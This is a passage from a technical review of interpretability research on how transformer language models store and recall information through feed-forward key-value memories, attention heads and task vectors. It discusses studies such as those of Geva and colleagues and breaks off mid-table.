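The neuron multiplies each token's probability by exp(m w_t · v), and the model then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The product w_t · v depends only on the weights, while m depends on the prompt.

In the Paris and Rome example, layer 2 adds the vector (1.5, −0.5). If a single neuron had added it, the scores for "Paris", "Rome" and "the" would be 3, −1 and 1, and the multipliers would be about 20.1, 0.37 and 2.7. Before layer 2 the probabilities were 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. After multiplying and rescaling, they are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The probability of "the" has not changed, even though its score is positive, because a token's probability rises only if its score is higher than a kind of average over the whole vocabulary. Geva and colleagues treat the rescaling factor as constant and so conclude that a positive score always raises a token's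 probability.

For the main experiment, graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens of 160 value vectors from the same 16-layer model, which the paper calls WikiLM, and of 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. They marked the tokens that shared a concept with at least three others. One value in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. This time the study included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and it also tested the total output of whole layers:

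| Share of top tokens that fitted a concept | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer outputs, without stop words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

People evidently see patterns in random lists of tokens, so the raw percentages for real value vectors are less impressive than they look. The difference between real and random vectors is still substantial. In WikiLM it is also larger than it looks, because much of the vocabulary consists of names and every pattern in the random vectors was a group of names. In GPT-2, the students linked 24.9 per cent of the real vectors' tokens to a concept based on meaning, compared with 4 per cent for the random ones.

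However, the outputs of whole layers were no easier to interpret than random vectors, apart from stop words (such as "the" and "of") and punctuation. The paper takes this as a reason to study single neurons, but it is also a problem for that approach, since the rest of the model receives only the whole layer's output. The paper acknowledges that value vectors might combine to produce new meanings.

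The concepts appeared in all layers, including the lower ones where values had not predicted the next word. This is possible because a neuron in an early layer can add information related to drinks without making "coffee" the predicted next word.

### Promotion or elimination?

A token can reach first place because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. To find out which is more common, Geva and colleagues ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 passages. They recorded the scores that each layer's ten largest neuron contributions gave to tokens that had just moved into first place permanently and to tokens that had just lost first place.

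| Average score from the ten largest contributions | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token that took first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token that lost first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, token that took first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, token that lost first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A few neurons strongly promoted the tokens that took first place, while the scores of the tokens that lost it averaged about zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a token loses first place because others overtake it.

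This conclusion is weaker than it looks. Only differences between tokens' scores affect the probabilities, so a score of zero does not mark a real boundary between promotion and elimination. Comparing each token's score with those of competing tokens would have been better. The ten largest contributions also typically make up only about 5 per cent of a layer's total, measured by vector length. In the last few layers, some of the largest contributions did push the leading token down strongly.

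In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) later identified two neurons in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B that clearly suppress the token "fraction". Ablating them raised the probability of "fractions" after the words "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74.

### Using the values to change the output

If value vectors promote concepts, activating the right ones should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2 for value vectors with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank" and picked ten by hand, which took less than five minutes. They then fixed those neurons' activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for a method that lowers the probability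 of undesirable words and 46.9 per cent for a list of banned words.

The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 21.7 to 25.3, compared with 23.9 for the second-best method. Using ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity score reduced toxic continuations only to 52.7 per cent, so the choice of neurons mattered a great deal.

This is good evidence that a value's top tokens can indicate how the value affects the output. It isn't evidence about the keys, because the neurons were active regardless of the input. It also doesn't show that these neurons normally keep GPT-2's output polite.

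The researchers also used the neurons to save computation. In WikiLM, the word that the model finally predicts often becomes the top candidate well before the last layer and stays there. The researchers grouped similar value vectors and used the most active groups at a layer to predict whether this had happened. Stopping at the predicted layer gave the full model's answer 94.1 per cent of the time and saved 20 per cent of the computation, or about 3 of the 16 layers. Simple classifiers that used the residual stream did about equally well, with 94.4 per cent accuracy and a saving of 18.8 per cent. The active neurons therefore indicate how far the prediction has progressed, but so do other activations.

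### Are neurons the right units?

Many researchers came to think that neurons were the wrong units for interpretation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A related network, the transcoder, learns to compute a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. In both networks, each feature has a key that activates it and a value that it adds to the output, as in the key-value formula.

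Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this extra training helps. They ran a standard set of tests on five models, comparing learned features with ordinary neurons and with a version that kept only the ten most active neurons. In addition, one of the researchers read the top ten texts for 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from. These are some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

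| | Description score | Probing accuracy | Uninterpretable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.85 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 23 |
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 32 |
| Model with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | not tested |

The description score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description of it. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can detect properties such as sentiment from the features. The features learned by autoencoders did only slightly better than the neurons, which supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion that neurons should be the standard of comparison. But a model with random weights did nearly as well on both tests, so such scores are weak evidence that neurons store knowledge. Autoencoders had a larger advantage in a test of separating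 two correlated properties, such as gender and profession, where they scored 0.17 and neurons 0.04, although the researchers considered that test unstable.

The human ratings also differ from those of the 2020 study, which found a pattern for every key. Here the reader recognised no pattern for 36 of 50 neurons. The two studies used different models and different standards. The new study required a clear pattern across the texts, while the 2020 study accepted one shared by three of them.

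The methods scored similarly but found partly different features. When compared by their value vectors, 41 per cent of the neurons had no close match in the transcoder, and 66 per cent of the transcoder's features had no close match among the neurons. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or invented features that the model does not have.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied this with 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both its key and its value closely matched those of one neuron. Neuron features were a small share of each transcoder's features but accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. Only neuron features reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and only they responded to small changes in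 the input as the original layer did. This suggests that many of the other features are products of the transcoder's training, although some represent recognisable concepts.

Neurons match specific phrases poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron were most active on the phrase. This was true of the transcoder feature for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, and of the neuron for almost none. Names like "Eiffel Tower" are also short, specific phrases, so it would be surprising if most of them had a neuron of their own.

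### Groups of neurons

The relevant unit may be a small group of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. They also found small sets that handled a single step of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state.

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, estimated which neurons had the most influence on each prediction, and grouped neurons that were often influential together. One group has six neurons in six layers between layers 2 and 14, and after "an" it promotes words that start with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", ablating all six changed the prediction greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. When they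 instead kept these six, along with four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the other 86,000 or so neurons in those six layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

Ablating any one of the six had almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would hide their importance, as with backup attention heads. The rule about "an" is in the weights of these layers, but no single key-value pair is responsible for it.

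Another group, of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, helps the model repeat a name from the prompt. Given a text about a malicious program called Delta.exe, the model predicted "Delta" at the right place with near certainty. Without the seven neurons, it predicted "location" instead. Since the name was in the prompt, these neurons cannot be where the model stores it. Feed-forward neurons can therefore be essential to an answer even if they only help pass information along.

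It is unclear how much of a model works this way. The groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and for the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3 per cent. The remaining predictions may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

### Splitting a neuron into parts

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) divided single neurons into parts with ROTATE, a method that uses only the model's weights. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near the average. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, their median kurtosis exceeded that of 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

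ROTATE starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby vector with higher kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. To test them, they had a language model describe each channel and write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71 and 58 per cent of channels passed. The rates were 49 and 46 per cent for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders, and 20 to 25 per cent for random descriptions.

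In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also tried a much simpler method, which repeatedly took a vector's top tokens and hid them. It did no better than chance. That result concerns the weights that determine when a neuron activates, so it does not contradict the 2022 findings about value vectors. But it shows that a list of top tokens can be a poor guide to when a neuron is active.

The researchers removed one channel at a time from value vectors and had the model put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87 to 90 per cent less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. Some of this effect is expected, because removing a direction that favours certain tokens makes those tokens rarer. The test shows that the channels can be removed separately, but it doesn't establish that the model uses them that way.

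### Effects through later layers

Like direct logit attribution, a list of a value's top tokens leaves out any effect the value has through later layers. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) includes these indirect effects.

Suppose that a feature adds a small vector v to the residual stream and that two more layers follow. Each layer has a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the approximate change in the layer's addition for a small change in its input. If the two matrices are J_1 and J_2, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the change in the final stream is

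(I + J_2)(I + J_1) v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v

The logit lens keeps only the first term. The next two terms are the separate responses of the two layers, and the last is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. Query Lens multiplies the whole sum by the unembedding matrix. For keys, it works backwards through the earlier layers to find which input tokens would most increase the activation. This also partly answers *MemoryLLM*'s objection, because it accounts for what earlier layers do to the input.

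Lee and colleagues tested the method on features from sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they listed each lens's top 25 tokens. The input score is the share of tokens that strongly activated the feature in real text and were on the list. For the output score, they forced the feature to be active, found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and counted how many were on the list.

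| Score, in per cent | Input, logit lens | Input, Query Lens | Output, logit lens | Output, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8 | 39.3 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7 | 21.8 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 9.4 |

The improvement is large for keys and modest for values. Query Lens had its greatest relative advantage when many layers separated the feature from the end of the model, which is where indirect effects should matter most. But even at the best output score, the list missed about 85 per cent of the tokens that the feature promoted most. Part of the reason may be that a Jacobian describes only small changes. If a later layer responds only when its input passes some threshold, a small change may have no effect while a large change has a large one.

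The formula would work equally well for an ordinary neuron's value vector, but the main tests did not include any. Both of Geva and colleagues' studies are based on the top tokens of value vectors. If neurons behave like these features, those tokens reveal only a small part of a neuron's effect on the output.

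## How does a model recall a fact, and at which layers?

The top tokens of a neuron's value vector do not show how a model gets from a question to its answer. In their 2023 study, Geva and colleagues traced the whole process for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with "Apple". The prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model has to supply the missing attribute. The researchers concluded that it does this in three steps:

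1. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about Beats Music to the residual stream at the subject's last token, "Music".
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation to the last position, "by".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out "Apple" from the subject's position and add it at "by".

The study used the 48-layer version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the 28-layer GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, the researchers took about 1,200 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the account doesn't cover what happens when a model is wrong or does not know. They looked only at the next token, so "Wash" was enough for "Washington".

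### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so information about Beats Music can reach "by" only through attention heads. Researchers use attention knockout to find the layers where this happens. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero after the softmax, and measure how much the answer's probability falls. Suppose a head at "by" gives "Beats Music" a total weight of 0.7 and each of the other three words 0.1. Blocking the subject reduces its weight to zero and raises the other three to about 0.33 each.

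Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which include the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

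Most of the subject's information comes from its last token. When the researchers blocked every subject token except the last, GPT-2's answer usually survived. When they left only a different subject token open, the answer typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability.

Part of the 60 per cent drop occurs because blocking the subject can also block the first position in the prompt. Both models depend heavily on that position, whatever word is there, and in "Beats Music is owned by" it is part of the subject. When the researchers left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 per cent. The peaks remained, so the conclusion about layers is more reliable than the size of the effect.

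### Enriching the subject

The position of "Music" cannot receive anything from "is owned by", because each position can draw only on earlier ones. Nothing there indicates which fact will be needed, so it would make sense for a model to gather many facts about the subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes models in which positions can also draw on later ones. In those models, attention in the first layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position. Word order can have a similar effect in ordinary models. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the subject's position can use it.

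To find out what the subject's position contains, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate. For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and very short tokens, which left a set of about 1,100 tokens. The attributes rate is the share of the top 50 tokens from the logit lens at the subject's last position that belong to this set. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

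The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at other positions. Most of these associations were not visible in the subject's embeddings, whose average had a rate of 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

The attributes rate counts a token if it appears anywhere in the paragraphs, so it measures association rather than knowledge. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

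Zeroing the output of ten early feed-forward layers at the subject's last position in GPT-2 reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent on average. Zeroing the attention output instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that the early feed-forward layers are necessary for the associations, but it does not prove that those layers store them. Zeroing ten of these layers removes about a fifth of all the feed-forward updates at that position. Later layers then receive very unusual input and might fail to add facts that they themselves store.

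Geva and colleagues also looked for neurons that add relevant concepts. For Beats Music, one of the neurons that contributed most in layer 20 had "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud" among its top tokens. Its value vector is the same for every prompt, so it probably represents consumer technology in general rather than who owns Beats Music. The researchers picked such examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

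### The relation arrives first

In the 2023 study, the evidence for the second step is weaker than for the others and comes mainly from attention knockout. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered the answer's probability by about 20 per cent, but by less than 5 per cent if the first position was left unblocked. In GPT-2, blocking attention to them in a single layer made no noticeable difference, which suggests that several layers carry the relation.

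Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order more directly with activation patching. Take a run that asks for the capital of France. Copying in the last position's state from a prompt about the language of France should change the answer to "French" if that state already controls the relation. Copying it from a prompt about the capital of Japan should change the answer to "Tokyo" if the state already controls the subject's part of the answer. This table gives the layer at which each kind of patch began to work more than 40 per cent of the time:

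| | Layers in model | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in all four models. In another test, Agarwal copied the state from "language of Japan" into "capital of France". At the best layer, 79 to 86 per cent of answers applied the new relation to the old subject, giving "French", while at most 11 per cent copied the answer "Japanese". So the middle layers at the last position can encode that the answer should be a language without yet encoding which one.

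The subject's information was available much earlier at its own position. In early layers, patching the word "France" changed the answer 90 to 100 per cent of the time, while patching the last position changed it only about 2 per cent of the time. In late layers, this pattern reversed. The prompts also included grammatical tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, so the order is not specific to facts about the world.

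Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found that the relation can also be decoded at the point of recall. They trained classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expressed, using what each attention head added just before the model wrote the answer. Accuracy was about 90 per cent in four Llama and Qwen models, but fell to about 65 per cent when the classifiers used only what the heads had brought from the subject's last token. Most of the difference presumably comes from the words that express the relation.

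### Extracting the answer

For the third step, Geva and colleagues multiplied the attention heads' combined output at the last position by the unembedding matrix. They counted an extraction event at any layer where the top token was the model's final answer. They did the same for feed-forward layers and repeated the attention test with some positions blocked.

| Queries with at least one extraction event | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
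|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, with the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with all other positions blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, with only the subject's last token and the last position open | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.3% | 41% |

Attention layers produce the answer more often, but feed-forward layers do so in a substantial minority of cases. In GPT-2, attention produced the answer at the same layers where blocking the subject impaired recall most.

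Attention did more than copy the top word from the subject's position. When GPT-2's attention output ranked the answer first, the logit lens ranked it about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. A few very low ranks can dominate such an average, but an answer like "Apple" may still often be missing from the top 50 tokens at "Music" shortly before the model uses that position to produce it.

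Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the upper attention layers the subject's state from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. Doing this at other positions had less effect.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence for the role of attention. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they selected the 10 per cent of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation in the prompt changed. They then removed only what those heads carried from the subject's last token to the last position. This changed a correct top prediction in 52 to 67 per cent of prompts. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed it in 8 to 12 per cent.

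### Facts in attention heads

The upper attention heads may also store facts. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry for "iPod" and "Apple" shows how much the head would raise the score of "Apple" if it attended to the bare embedding of "iPod".

In 30.2 per cent of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3 per cent of GPT-J's, at least one attention head linked a subject token to the answer, meaning the answer was among the head's top ten tokens for that subject token. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 of 1,200 heads. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and their strongest links included hundreds of pairs such as Korea and Seoul.

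Some of the links look more like guesses from a name than facts about a person. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head linked "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam", which was the correct answer. Another head linked "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish". A model could get many such questions right without having stored anything about the individual. Anyone looking for a model's memory of a private person would have to rule out guesses from the name.

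The method finds no matching head for 60 to 70 per cent of extraction events. This may be partly because heads read states that earlier layers have already changed, not bare embeddings. Still, if the links are real, the weights behind "Apple" could be in both the early feed-forward layers and the later attention heads.

### What the three steps rest on

Some of these findings come from intervening in the model, some from projecting vectors onto the vocabulary as the logit lens does, and some from both:

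| Finding by Geva and colleagues | Intervention | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject reach the last position at different layers | Block attention | Probability of the answer |
| The subject's position holds related words | None | Vocabulary projection |
| Early feed-forward layers supply these words | Zero their output | Vocabulary projection |
| Attention extracts the answer | None, or block attention | Vocabulary projection |
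| Extraction needs an enriched subject | Substitute early states | Vocabulary projection |
| Heads link subjects to attributes | None | Vocabulary projection of weights |

Only attention knockout measures the effect on the model's actual answer. The 88 per cent figure also comes from an intervention, but it measures a fall in the share of related words in a logit lens reading.

One limitation the researchers acknowledge is that vocabulary projection only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. They doubt that this explains the rise in the attributes rate, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. This is a reasonable defence of the overall trend, but it does not establish at which layer the model has gathered enough information about the subject.

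The other limitation is leakage. If a researcher blocks attention between two positions at layer 20, information may already have crossed between them at layer 10. Blocking a range of layers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A large drop still shows that the blocked connections matter, but information may have moved between the positions even when the drop is small.

### How early is the subject ready?

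Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured enrichment without the logit lens. They took the subject's state after a given layer and held it fixed in all higher layers, which prevented further processing at that position. They looked for the earliest layer at which freezing the state still let the model answer correctly. On 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, this was on average between layers 4 and 5 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, and at about layer 8 in the 36-layer Qwen3 8B. A few facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

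In GPT-2, by contrast, the attributes rate was still rising in the upper layers. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that later layers can use a fact well before the logit lens can detect it.

Hochman and colleagues also tested which of these early layers were necessary. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's embedding through a few chosen layers and filled in the others with states from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", it did not need Merkel's information in those other layers. The shortest sequences that still gave the correct answer contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A third of Llama's sequences and 79 per cent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer between their first and last.

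For over 80 per cent of the facts, a longer sequence of layers also worked. These alternatives ended much deeper, on average at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The researchers do not know whether the models ever use them in a normal run, and their search probably missed others.

The subject's final state was also not always sufficient. When only the higher layers received it and the lower layers received the other person's states, Llama recovered the right answer about 56 per cent of the time and Qwen 44 per cent. In the remaining cases, the last position apparently also needed information from the subject's earlier states.

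Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model does not retrieve a fact at any single layer, and that its weights store facts across several layers. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because a layer necessary for recall might only help to recognise the name or put the fact into a usable form.

### A sum of partial answers

*Summing Up the Facts* found that attention in Pythia-2.8b, another language model, was less selective than the three-step account suggests. In that account, attention retrieves the one attribute needed at the last position. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads promoted facts about the subject even when they were irrelevant to the question, and others promoted possible answers to the question whatever the subject was. The right answer scored highest because both groups of heads promoted it.

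For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", suppose that heads attending to the subject add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and heads attending to the relation add 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then has 4 and the other three have 2, so "Italy" is about seven times as likely as each of them, though neither group alone would have singled it out.

Heads that read the subject promoted "basketball" even for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The outputs of heads that read the relation barely depended on the subject, and replacing them with outputs from prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average. Some heads read both the subject and the relation. Feed-forward layers at the last position promoted many possible answers without favouring the right one.

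This could explain why attention in GPT-2 still produced the answer in 30 per cent of queries when the subject was blocked. A head that promotes all large technology companies after "is owned by" will sometimes rank "Apple" first. A component can therefore make a large direct contribution to the right answer without using any information about the subject.

The evidence comes mostly from using direct logit attribution on a small handwritten dataset, and this method misses indirect effects. The paper also counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. However, Niwa and colleagues used interventions and facts that change over time, and found contributions that add up in a similar way. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but for 2020 it is "Juventus".

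The year affected the answer by two routes, one of which ran through the subject. Information about the year reached the subject's position in early to middle layers. Copying the state of the subject's last token from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raised the logit of "Real Madrid" and lowered that of "Juventus", but hardly changed those of other clubs. Enrichment can therefore depend on earlier context and need not produce the same facts each time.

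Information about the year also reached the last position directly, from the middle layers onwards. Transferring only this signal from one prompt to the other restored 37 to 49 per cent of the difference between the two answers' logits. The same transfer restored at most 1 per cent when the feed-forward outputs at the last position were held fixed. The feed-forward layers were therefore essential to this route, although in the 2023 account attention plays the main role at that position.

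When Niwa and colleagues allowed only one route at a time, the sum of the two effects was within 7 per cent of the effect with both routes open. The route through the subject accounted for 64 to 75 per cent of the total for political offices, but 20 to 46 per cent for sports teams. They tested only English prompts that begin with the year.

If models recall facts by such one-way paths, this may also help explain why a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. *Summing Up the Facts* points out that strengthening the path from A's position to B does not strengthen a path in the other direction.

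### Do other models recall facts the same way?

The flow from the subject to the last position appears in very different models. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted attention knockout to Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. They used 672 facts that all the compared models could recall. In both Mamba and GPT-2, blocking information from the subject in the upper-middle layers clearly reduced the answer's probability. Llama 3 and Mistral followed the transformer pattern.

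GPT-2 depended on the relation mostly in very early layers, but Mamba depended on it only in later ones. In some Mamba models, blocking the last token's link to itself in late layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1. The researchers could not explain this increase, but an intervention can change a model in ways unrelated to the information it is meant to remove.

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that three multilingual models recalled facts through largely the same process as English models. Enrichment of the subject did not depend on the language of the prompt, but extraction of the answer did.

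The clearest challenge to the first step comes from Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 prompts. In one test, they zeroed attention or feed-forward layers at the subject's last position, five layers at a time, and measured the change in a version of the attributes rate that also accepts words of similar meaning. In GPT-2 and most Llama models, the rate fell sharply when they zeroed early feed-forward layers. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention layers also caused a large drop. The researchers concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

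Another of their tests points the other way. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which damaged the answer, and then partly repaired it by restoring a clean state at the subject's last token. Finally, they kept either the attention or the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, in the layers where each had seemed most important, to see how much of the repair was lost:

| Share of the repair lost | Attention kept noisy | Feed-forward kept noisy |
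|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen looks almost the same as Llama. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention's role because information can take other paths around a blocked layer. They may be right, but their preferred knockout test measures related words rather than the model's answer to the prompt. Together, the tests suggest that early attention helps Qwen models build the subject's representation, but not that it stores the facts.

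The difference does not consistently follow model family either. LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The researchers suspected that Qwen needed attention to combine the pieces of a long name, but the pattern remained when the subject was a single token. They also could not explain it by the size of the feed-forward layers, the number of attention heads or the vocabulary.

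Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, also found differences between model families when they separated the request (information about which fact to retrieve) from the fact itself. They asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models which continent a country is in. In Qwen, changing the part of the final position's state that identified the country changed the continent that formed in later layers. In a related test on Llama, they found no sustained range of layers where changing the request had such an effect. Many models may recall facts in the same general order, but layer numbers from one model don't reliably apply to another.

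The account is also limited to facts stored in the weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts stated in the prompt, such as the name of a user's dog. Blocking attention from the answer's position to the word "dog" made no difference in any range of layers. Blocking attention to the name itself removed 59 per cent of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in layers 23 to 27. The model read the name from where the user had written it and had not copied it to the subject's position.

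## Where does a model hold the task it has been given?

A prompt can give a model both a task and an input to apply it to. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the task is to give the opposite and the answer is "slow". When a model recalls a fact, the relation being asked about works much like a task. Agarwal's patching experiments showed that the last position can encode that the answer should be a language before it encodes which one.

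The logit lens is better suited to finding the answer than the task. When the task is to give the opposite of "fast", "slow" is a likely next word but "opposite" is not. A state that represents the task should also lead to "slow" after "fast" and to "dry" after "wet", so it can't specify the answer itself. It can lead to the right answer by changing what later layers compute, but the lens skips those layers. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks mainly by moving vectors from one prompt to another.

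### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They suspected that early layers compress the examples into one vector at the last arrow, and that later layers apply this vector to "Corn". They could not confirm this from an ordinary run, because the early layers can also use "Corn" and the later layers can also attend to the examples.

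To separate the two stages, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This saved state, which they called a task vector, contains nothing about corn. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and overwrote the arrow's state at layer L with the task vector.

The experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, plurals and capital cities, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With task vectors, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without task vectors or examples, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. The vectors worked badly for some tasks. GPT-J always converted capital letters to lower case when it had examples, but only 46 per cent of the time with the vector.

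A task vector could also override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the researchers inserted a vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the inserted task 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

The best L was a similar intermediate layer in all seven models, despite their different depths. A transplant works best at this layer, but it may not be where the model infers the task. A vector saved too early may not yet contain the task, and one inserted too late leaves few layers to apply it. The researchers had to search for L using examples with known answers. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) lists this need for labelled examples as a drawback of several such methods.

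Hendel and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the vectors themselves. These are the results for translating French into English:

| | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with task vector | Accuracy with examples | Among the vector's top 20 tokens |
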